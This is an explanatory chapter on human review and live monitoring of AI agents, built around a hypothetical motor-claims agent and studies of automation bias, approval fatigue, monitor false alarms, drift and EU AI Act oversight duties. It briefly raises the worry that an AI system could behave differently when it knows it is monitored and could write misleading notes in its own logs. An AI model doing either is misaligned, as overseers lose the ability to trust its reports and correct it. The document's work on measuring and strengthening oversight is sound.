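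People tend to move from approving an agent's actions towards supervising it as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that this is because they are actively monitoring the agent, which may be right. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so the figures don't show that experienced users catch dangerous actions more often.

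Programmers can also usually undo what an agent has done. Anthropic's model-generated estimates suggest that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer platform are irreversible, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example. The motor-claims agent writes to customers all day, so the insurer has more need than a programmer to approve an agent's actions.

### What has to be true for approval to work

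A human reviewer can stop an agent's error only if they see the relevant evidence, have time to examine it, can recognise the error, are willing to disagree, and have the power to change the result. If each condition holds for 90% of the agent's errors, independently of the others, the reviewer will stop only 59% of those errors (0.9⁵). A common argument for letting agents do high-stakes work is that a person approves every decision, but this approval doesn't ensure that errors are caught.

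**Evidence.** Suppose the handler's screen shows "Dented door, £380, covered, pay". She can judge whether that sounds plausible, but to check whether it is true she needs the photographs, the repair estimate and the policy clause.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in two models, one that used tools and left a record of doing so, and one that only reasoned. With the reasoning-only model, physicians trusted a wrong answer in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37. They made such mistakes significantly less often with the tool-using model. When they found circular logic or invented facts in its record, they also marked down its final answer in 49 of 50 cases. The two models differed in other ways, so the visible record may not explain the whole improvement.

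Reviewers need to see the evidence itself, even when the agent explains its decision. If the claims agent writes that it has checked the ferry clause, the handler still needs to see the clause. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

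A board report that gives only the review rate hides how long reviewers spend on each case. Agent A's review rate of 40% means 4,000 cases a month. At six minutes each, the reviews take 400 hours, roughly the work of three people. At two minutes each, they take 133 hours, or the work of one person. Two minutes is probably enough for a windscreen invoice, but a disputed collision may have two statements, a dozen photographs and a garage estimate to check.

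The experimental evidence on time pressure is not clear-cut. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images by eye, then received AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to match the advice. This corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which was about 7% of assessments. The resulting errors seemed larger under pressure, but the researchers had too little data to test this properly. Checking a claim file also takes longer than estimating a percentage from one image, and a hurried handler may not open the documents at all.

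**Recognising the error.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI systems, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

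Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The second group still got good advice in three of the six cases, so the effect on the other three was probably larger than these averages show. However, no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

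Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. An insurer's handlers may be in much the same position as those radiologists if its agent performs well for the first few months.

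Some errors are hard to recognise even without a misleading suggestion. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians rating real patient visits agreed only weakly on whether there had been an error, with a kappa of 0.26.

**Willingness to disagree.** *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some decided alone, and others had advice from one of two predictive systems, neither of them a language model. One system ignored gender and nationality. The other used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

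Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They had tended to favour women when deciding alone, but favoured men when using the discriminatory system. Still, they did not obey blindly, and chose even an applicant with a much better grade from the system only about 55% of the time. People also overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, which is why Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the system.

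A claims handler has similar reasons to stay quiet. Rejecting a proposal takes longer than accepting it, and if the agent has wrongly proposed a refusal, correcting it costs her employer money. The insurer can reduce this pressure by writing a rule on when to override and not counting overrides against a handler's targets.

**The power to change the result** is the easiest condition to test. Staff can reject some dummy payments and check that no money moves. They should also track what happens to the rejected claims. If a claim returns to the agent, which proposes the same payment until a different handler accepts it, the rejection has only delayed the payment.

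### Trials in which review worked better

Review can improve results if the reviewer gets help at the right moment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in 2026 with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the 2025 trial, three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors, this time in the output of ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the assessments from three models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

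The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, but the traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it showed physicians which cases to examine. Its success in live work would depend on whether the other models detected the error. They may more easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into one model's answer than one that all the models tend to make.

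In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read samples with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, pathologists adopted its wrong answer and became less accurate. That is far better than the radiologists did, perhaps because the pathologists had good evidence in front of them and a well-defined question to answer. The total harm was also limited because the AI was wrong in only 2% of observations, compared with 30% of the later mammograms. That doesn't explain why the pathologists caught a larger share of the errors, though, and one might expect people to be less alert when errors are rare.

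The roles can also be reversed, so that a person decides and a model looks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* tested this with patients in ordinary clinics. According to physician raters, clinicians who had the model's checks made 12.7% fewer treatment errors. The clinician has to form a view before the model comments, which removes the temptation to adopt the model's answer without thinking. The insurer would save little labour this way, since handlers would still decide every claim, but the arrangement might be worthwhile for write-offs.

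The order of the human and AI opinions may matter less than this suggests. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians received the AI's view as either a first or a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was reliably better than the AI alone. An insurer therefore can't assume that adding a person to a good agent will improve its decisions.

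Most of these results come from experiments with invented or selected cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real work. One live trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's assessment and those who didn't. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is some evidence, but the notes would also differ little if physicians relied on the chatbot and it mostly reached the conclusions they would have reached anyway.

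### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

Most of the requests are for safe, routine commands, so a 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error, since they may just prefer another approach. A better test is to show people a request they should reject. Anthropic did this through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request on screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The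 rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so professionals guarding their own systems might do better. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Part of the drop over a session may come from differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

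Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the experiment if such changes are rare enough to get proper attention. Three handlers sharing 4,000 claims would each see about 60 a day, and a single handler spending two minutes on each claim would see about 180. If those include every windscreen payment, the insurer might do better to leave small payments to fixed checks and a daily cap, and give the handlers fewer, harder claims.

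People reject some of what a model produces. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. A clinician can easily ignore a draft and write her own reply, whereas a programmer who refuses a command holds up the work. The drafts did not consistently make the work faster, however, so this closer attention took time.

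### What an override rate can and can't show

The *override rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which the person changes the agent's result. Suppose handlers review 4,000 claims a month and change 2% of them, or 80. The agent may have been wrong on only those 80 claims, in which case the handlers caught every error. It could instead have been wrong on 800, in which case they caught a tenth of the errors and missed 720.

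Test results may help distinguish between these explanations. In the release test, Agent A was wrong on 38% of the claims that its rule sent to people. If handlers then changed only 2% of such claims in live use, either the claims had become far easier or the handlers were missing most of the errors. But the agent and its claims may have changed since the test, so the insurer needs to measure its reviewers' performance directly.

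As with the grader, the insurer can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by adding cases it knows to be wrong. A senior handler takes a closed claim and changes one thing, such as the amount, the payee or the clause the agent cites. The altered claim then goes into the ordinary queue. If a reviewer catches 45 out of 50, the insurer can be 95% confident that she catches between 78% and 97% of errors like these. If she catches 5, the range is 3% to 22%. Fifty cases are therefore plenty to tell an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one.

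The result also gives an estimate of the agent's own error rate *e*. If *o* is the override rate and *c* is the share of inserted errors that handlers catch, then

$$e \approx \frac{o}{c}$$

If handlers override 2% of the agent's decisions and catch 50% of inserted errors, the agent is wrong on about 4% of reviewed claims, and half of those errors get through. This estimate assumes that every override is correct and that real errors are as easy to notice as inserted ones. Someone should also check a sample of overrides, because a handler who rejected every claim would catch all 50 inserted errors but delay thousands of honest claimants.

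If three handlers each review fifty inserted cases a month, at six minutes a case, the reviews take 15 hours in total, less than 4% of the 400 hours. Writing the cases takes longer, particularly because handlers will learn to spot last month's tricks. The payment service also has to block inserted claims, so that a handler who approves one doesn't send money to the wrong person. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command ran nothing dangerous.

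The insurer should tell handlers that it inserts such cases, without saying which they are. This will probably make them more attentive, so the measured catch rate applies only while the practice continues. If managers use the results mainly to punish people, handlers may start rejecting anything unusual. It makes more sense to look first at working conditions, since a handler who catches 90% of errors at six minutes a claim but 40% at two needs more time per claim.

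### Reviewers who rarely decide unaided

A handler who mostly checks the agent's proposals gets less practice at deciding claims herself, and may become worse at noticing when the agent is wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than for automation bias. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small set of trial interviews, cites a review suggesting that reliance on decision support could gradually reduce physicians' opportunities to practice diagnostic reasoning. The paper presents this as a long-term risk and does not measure loss of skill.

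The insurer can guard against it by hiding the agent's answer on some claims until the handler has decided. If it does this for 200 of the 4,000 claims, and an unaided decision takes 15 minutes instead of six, this adds a moderate 30 hours of work a month. Comparing the handlers' decisions with the agent's answers will also reveal natural errors that nobody thought to insert. Handlers also stay able to take over if the insurer has to withdraw the agent.

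### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives one legal definition of human oversight. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply it in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

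- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

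*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) emphasises that the law requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. It cites draft Commission guidelines under which a system stays in the high-risk class if the person placed after it can't in fact overturn its output. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers who are competent and trained and who have enough authority. The law therefore addresses a reviewer's power to change the result fairly directly, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

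Critics object that Article 14 gives people a task they cannot perform. Overseers are supposed to notice rare errors made by a system that is usually right, and they will trust it more and check it less as it improves. Telling them to remain aware of automation bias seems a weak remedy. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. If oversight fails, the person who approved the output may also be blamed for an error that few people in that position would have caught.

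One reply is that Article 14 requires suitable tools for the people in charge rather than relying on their vigilance alone, and the warnings in the 2026 trial show that such tools can help. The article also treats oversight as one protection among several, since its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, similarly describes oversight as one layer of safety that cannot address every risk.

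The objection holds for a reviewer who gets a summary, two minutes and a reminder to be careful, but it is much weaker against oversight that the deployer has tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance that range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular use. A checklist is cheap, but an insurer could tick every box even if its reviewers caught only one error in ten. Experiments take more money and expertise, although an insurer could do much of the work by inserting known errors into its claims queue and counting how many the handlers find. The text of Article 14 does not specify which kind of evidence a company must produce.

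## Monitoring an agent in use

A handler who approves payments one claim at a time is unlikely to notice that the agent made twice as many mistakes this month as last month. *Monitoring* means measuring an agent's work as a whole while it is in use, to check whether it still performs as well as it did at release. It is harder than testing because nobody has written down the right answers in advance, and the mistakes affect real people.

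In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, gathered practitioners' views on monitoring in three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. In NIST's report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) divide monitoring into six questions: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and what wider effects it has. They found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but no trusted standards for doing it. Participants were often unsure what to measure, how often, and who should act on the results. NIST did not test any methods, so the report is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what works.

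### What to record

For each claim, the insurer should keep the trajectory, the version of every part of the configured system, the policy wording in force that day, any human approval, and the outcome. The approval record should include what the handler saw and how long she spent on it. The outcome may not be known for months, and could be a complaint, an appeal or an unexpectedly large bill from the garage.

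All these records for a claim need to include its claim number. Otherwise the insurer may know that complaints have doubled but not which version of the agent handled the claims. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to combine logs from systems that run in different places. At the insurer, a software supplier might hold the trajectories, while the payments are in a finance system and the complaints are in a customer-service database.

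The logs will contain descriptions of injuries, bank details and photographs of people's homes, so the insurer should limit who can read them and decide when to delete them. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Moffatt waited fifteen months for a decision about Air Canada's chatbot, so an insurer that deleted its logs after six months could lose evidence before a dispute ended. A company selling cover against the agent's errors might also want to see the logs.

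### Live measures

The most informative measure is the *audited error rate*. Each month, the insurer draws a random sample of finished claims, and senior handlers decide each one again without seeing the agent's answer. If they find that the agent got 6 of 300 claims wrong, its estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

If the auditors find 12 errors the next month, the rate appears to have doubled, but the difference could be chance. The insurer would need to audit roughly 1,100 claims in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 4%. It can use a smaller monthly sample if it is willing to wait several months for an answer. As in the release test, it should also add rare and costly claims to the sample and report them separately.

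Other measures cost less to collect but are harder to interpret. If the agent escalates 30% of claims instead of 40%, it may have improved, or it may have stopped recognising difficult claims. A reversal on appeal is good evidence of an error, because somebody has examined the claim closely, but it arrives late. A sudden rise in the cost per claim may mean that the agent keeps repeating a failed search. The insurer should include handlers' time in that cost, because computing costs can fall when the agent passes more work to people.

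These measures are easier to interpret together. A fall in escalations is reassuring if the audited error rate is steady, but worrying if the error rate on claims the agent settles alone is rising.

### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose that handlers wrongly approve 100 of the agent's proposed refusals in a month. Twenty claimants appeal and 15 win, so the appeals reveal only 15 of the 100 errors, and the other 85 claimants go without their money. If the insurer then makes its appeal form harder to find, perhaps only ten people will appeal, and reversals will fall by about half even though the agent is no better.

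Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, express this as an equation for the number of complaints in a week:

$$C = \pi V \varphi + u$$

Here *V* is the number of cases, *φ* is the share that fail, *π* is the share of affected people who complain, and *u* is random variation. A fall in *C* suggests that the agent has improved only if *V* and *π* have stayed the same. *π* is likely to vary between groups. A claimant who reads English poorly, or who assumes that an insurer knows its own policy, may accept a wrong refusal that others would fight. Overpaid claimants have little reason to complain.

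A random audit doesn't depend on complaints, but it can still miss errors that leave no trace in the file. If the agent never asked for a repair estimate, an auditor who sees only the file may agree that the damage was minor. The insurer could call a small sample of refused and low-paid claimants to ask what the agent missed. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute because people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy, as one participant in the NIST workshops said.

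Late complaints can also make an agent seem to be improving when it isn't. If people are still complaining in June about claims from March, most complaints about June's claims have yet to arrive. The insurer should group complaints by the date of the agent's action and, when comparing months, count only complaints made within a fixed period of that action, such as 90 days.

### Automated monitors and false alarms

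An *automated monitor* is a program or model that checks the agent's runs and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Fixed checks can find a duplicate payment or a payee who is not on the policy. A language model can look for problems that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as a misleading letter. Unlike an audit, an automated monitor can check every claim. If the insurer holds payments for 24 hours, the monitor can also catch some errors before the money is sent.

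Most alerts may be false even if the monitor is good. Suppose that 1% of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims contain a serious error. The monitor detects 90% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims. It therefore raises 90 real alerts and 495 false ones:

$$0.90 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900 = 585$$

Only 15% of the alerts are real, because there are 99 times as many correct claims as seriously wrong ones. The 585 alerts are still useful, since the same number of claims chosen at random would contain only about six serious errors. At six minutes each, the alerts take about 59 hours to check, compared with 1,000 hours for all the claims.

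The insurer can change the monitor's alert threshold or require a second monitor to agree. The rates below are invented, and the last row assumes that two monitors as good as the original make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Share that are real | Serious errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 97% | 15% | 1,582 | 6% | 3 |
| Original threshold | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 10 |
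| High threshold | 70% | 1% | 169 | 41% | 30 |
| Two monitors must agree | 81% | 0.25% | 106 | 77% | 19 |

The best threshold depends on what an error costs. Moving from the original threshold to the high one saves 416 checks, or £4,160 at £10 a check, but misses 20 more serious errors. If each error wrongly denies a claimant £3,000, claimants lose £60,000 in total. By the same arithmetic, even the low threshold would be worthwhile, but 94% of its alerts would be false, which could cause the same fatigue as repeated requests for approval.

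The second monitor in the table looks attractive because its errors are assumed to be independent of the first monitor's. If both monitors are language models that flag the same unusual but honest invoices, requiring them to agree will remove few false alarms. The second check would be better if it used different evidence, such as the bank's payment record or a call to the garage. Such evidence also matters because, as Rao and colleagues note, some researchers worry that an AI system could behave differently when it knows it is being monitored. An agent that can write a misleading note in its own log should still have no way to alter the bank's records.

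Measuring how many errors a monitor misses is difficult. At the original threshold, the 9,415 claims without an alert contain only 10 serious errors, so an audit of 300 of them would probably find none. The insurer can instead test the monitor by inserting altered claims, as it does to measure its reviewers.

Watching many measures also produces false alarms. If the insurer tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, the chance of at least one that week is 64%. For measures that rarely matter, the insurer should therefore require a larger change before raising an alarm, or wait for a second week's data before acting on an alarm.

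### Four sources of drift

*Drift* is a change in the agent, its cases or its surroundings that makes earlier test results out of date. When its error rate rises, the insurer needs to know what has changed, because retraining the auditors won't help if the policy database is returning the wrong dates.

| What has changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Winter brings more collisions on ice | Compare the current mix of claims with the mix in the test |
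| Model | The supplier updates a model but keeps its name | Rerun a fixed set of claims with copied tools |
| Tools | The policy database changes its date format | Rerun the same claims with read-only access to the live tools |
| Raters | A new auditor is stricter than her colleagues | Have two auditors decide the same claims |

The insurer could rerun 200 old claims every week, both with unchanging copies of the agent's tools and with the live tools. If the success rate drops with the copies, the cause is probably the model. If the agent does well with the copies but badly with the live tools, one of the live tools has probably changed. The insurer should run each claim several times, or it may mistake the agent's ordinary inconsistency for drift. If neither set of results changes but the audited error rate rises, the cause is probably a change in the new claims or in how people judge them.

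A supplier can change a model without changing its name. Some suppliers offer a dated snapshot, which removes one source of drift, but the insurer's claims and databases will keep changing.

Replacing the model that grades an agent's work can shift the scores and make it look as though the agent has changed. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the same scoring guide to the same work tasks to judge how exposed jobs are to AI. The highest of the three models' average scores was 3.6 times the lowest. In one analysis, the choice of model changed the estimated effect from negative and statistically significant to positive and not significant. An insurer that changes its grader should have the old and new versions score the same claims before it compares this month's scores with last month's.

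### Six months of ratings for an interviewing agent

Zhang and Esposito followed one agent in real use from March to August 2026. The agent, Zara, conducted tens of thousands of job interviews a week by voice and video for micro1, a company that recruits people for AI-training and other remote work. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a checklist with nine parts, such as response delay, interruptions and sound quality. The average of the nine scores is the study's *stability index*. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or lost data.

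Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. On recordings from the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

Zhang and Esposito treat each score *y* as the sum of three things:

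$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

The agent's reliability in batch *t* is *θ<sub>t</sub>*, the strictness of reviewer *r* is *γ<sub>r</sub>*, and *ε<sub>irt</sub>* covers everything particular to interview *i*. Because A and B scored interviews from the same batches, the difference between their averages can't come from a change in the agent between batches. Zhang and Esposito could therefore estimate how much stricter B was and remove that difference.

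The index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month without the adjustment, but by 0.53 over the whole period with it, because B's arrival had lowered the average just as the agent was improving. A's scores alone also improved by 0.124 a month, which is good evidence that the adjustment did not create the trend. This check can't rule out that A became more lenient over the six months.

A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because B was much harsher than A about response delays but almost equally strict about whether the video froze. B also flagged fewer critical failures, and the gap between them on the index varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. An insurer should likewise compare its auditors separately on payments, refusals and letters. At least one auditor should work on every batch, and two auditors should share part of each one.

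The average score also hid a rise in critical failures. Their adjusted rate rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, while the index was improving, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August. A fault that overwrote some recordings may have caused part of the apparent increase, since 73% of critical failures were problems with matching sound to picture. In micro1's own summary, the rate for the last, incomplete batch was 0%, but that batch had only 35 recordings, so the true rate could have been as high as about 8%.

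A person can notice problems that a detailed checklist doesn't cover. When micro1 was testing a version of Zara before release, reviewers' overall impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely changed. The insurer's audit form should therefore include a question about whether the agent handled the claim well overall, in addition to its specific questions.

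### How long the evidence lasted

Zara's scores changed even when micro1 recorded no new release. The largest jump, of 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded release. An unrecorded change to the software, an update to the underlying model, or a different mix of applicants could explain it. Zhang and Esposito can't tell which, partly because the scored recordings had no identifier linking them to an applicant or a job.

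They estimated how quickly a score goes out of date by treating these unexplained changes as random movement. If *P* is the variance of the estimate at the last evaluation and *q* is the variance that each further week adds, then after *s* weeks the variance is

$$P + qs$$

The typical unexplained movement in one week was 0.086 standard deviations, so *q* is 0.086², or about 0.0074. After roughly five weeks, the uncertainty reaches 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the largest change around any release. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the agent's true score then has about a one-in-three chance of differing from the last estimate by more than 0.20 standard deviations.

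The five-week figure has a 95% range of one to 21 weeks and depends heavily on the jump in late May. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for that jump separately, they found no detectable drift in the index outside the releases. Evidence about this agent seems to have stayed reliable until something suddenly changed. The insurer should measure its own agent's drift instead of adopting five weeks as a standard.

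Complaint data support the finding that Zara improved. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled, and tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. When measured only to the end of August, the fall relative to technical tickets was 8% a month and not statistically significant. The applicants also changed, with fewer coming through referrals, which may have affected how readily they complained.

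None of this shows that the evaluations caused the improvement. Micro1 evaluated the agent throughout, so there is no unevaluated agent to compare it with. Whether the findings led to repairs is a separate question. The reviewers' pay totaled $7,806 a month. If each support ticket costs $100 to handle, the program would pay for itself by causing about 18% of September's reduction in tickets, but the study can't show whether it did.

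Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to the company's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026) and his biography at Tech Policy Press. The working paper gives no affiliations or conflict-of-interest statement. Micro1 benefits from evidence that its interviewer is improving, and perhaps also from greater demand for human evaluators, whom it could recruit. To its credit, the paper reports the rise in critical failures and does not claim that the evaluations worked. The study is preliminary and covers one agent and three reviewers. Its finding about reviewers is the most convincing because it comes from direct comparisons within the same batches, while the estimates of drift and improvement depend on more assumptions.

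### How often to evaluate

Evaluating an agent more often costs more, but waiting longer means relying on older evidence. Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for balancing the two. If the insurer evaluates every *h* weeks, its average weekly cost is approximately

$$\frac{c}{h} + \kappa\left(P_0 + \frac{qh}{2}\right)$$

Here *c* is the cost of one evaluation, *q* is the variance that drift adds each week, and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the variance that remains just after an evaluation. The symbol *κ* (kappa, though unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the weekly loss from each unit of variance, because the insurer makes worse decisions when it knows less about its agent. The drift term is *qh*/2 because the added variance grows from zero to *qh* between evaluations, and its average is half of that. If *P*<sub>0</sub> hardly depends on *h*, the cost is lowest when

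$$h^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

Suppose an audit of 300 claims costs £3,000. The insurer judges that an uncertainty of 0.2 standard deviations, which is a variance of 0.04, costs it and its customers £1,500 a week. Then *κ* is 1,500/0.04, or £37,500. With *q* at 0.01, the best interval is

$$h^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3{,}000}{37{,}500 \times 0.01}} = 4 \text{ weeks}$$

If *q* quadruples to 0.04, the interval halves to two weeks. Because *q* is a variance, quadrupling it means that the agent's typical weekly movement doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

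*κ* is the hardest number to estimate. Zhang and Esposito did not know it for micro1, so they did not calculate the company's best interval. The square root reduces the effect of mistakes, so an estimate of *κ* that is four times too high only halves the interval. The rule also assumes gradual drift, precise evaluations and someone who will act on the results. It works poorly for sudden changes like the one in May, so the insurer should also evaluate the agent after every change it knows about. If the agent pays the wrong person, the insurer should respond without waiting four weeks.

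### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act applies to *providers*, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and put them on the market or into service under their own names. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's lifetime, and use the data to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and the provider must have a written plan for it. After amendments in July 2026, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for these plans.

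The article does not set an interval between evaluations, a sample size or an acceptable error rate. In practice, the provider may depend on deployers for its data. A company that sells claims agents to 30 insurers could notice a fault that appears at all of them, but only the insurers know which refusals were reversed on appeal. Each contract should specify which outcomes the insurer will report.

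Deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties under Article 26, which start on the same dates as the oversight duties in Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that deployers must monitor the system and, if its use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. An agent that interviews job applicants could well be high-risk, while a motor-claims agent may not be.

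### Who acts on an alert

One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The deployer needs a named reviewer, someone with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happened. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, points out that an organisation chart is not enough.

At the insurer, a handler on duty could receive each alert and hold the payment while she checks the claim. If she finds an error, she corrects the claim and looks for others like it. When several alerts have the same cause, she passes them to a manager who can change what the agent is allowed to do.

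Narrowing the agent's authority makes sense when the insurer can identify the affected claims. If the agent keeps misreading the ferry clause, the insurer can send every ferry claim to a person and let the agent keep handling windscreen claims. As with the payment caps, software outside the agent has to enforce the restriction.

The insurer should pause the agent after a serious error if it can't tell which other claims are at risk. It should also pause the agent if the logs or monitors stop working, since a lack of alerts would no longer show that the agent is working properly. The handler on duty should be able to order a pause without asking the manager whose budget benefits from the agent. But an unnecessary pause takes up a lot of staff time. The agent receives about 330 claims a day, and processing them by hand at 15 minutes each would take 83 hours, or roughly eleven handlers for a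 day. If the insurer doesn't have eleven handlers free, they should start with people stranded without a car, and most windscreen claims can wait.

The insurer should withdraw an agent when errors remain above the company's limit after repeated repairs, or when the agent needs so much checking that people could do the work more cheaply. It may also have to withdraw one if the supplier retires the model and the replacement fails the release test. Before anyone restarts a paused agent, a manager should record what caused the problem, which claims it affected, and what evidence shows that the agent can safely resume.

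## Repairing errors and testing again

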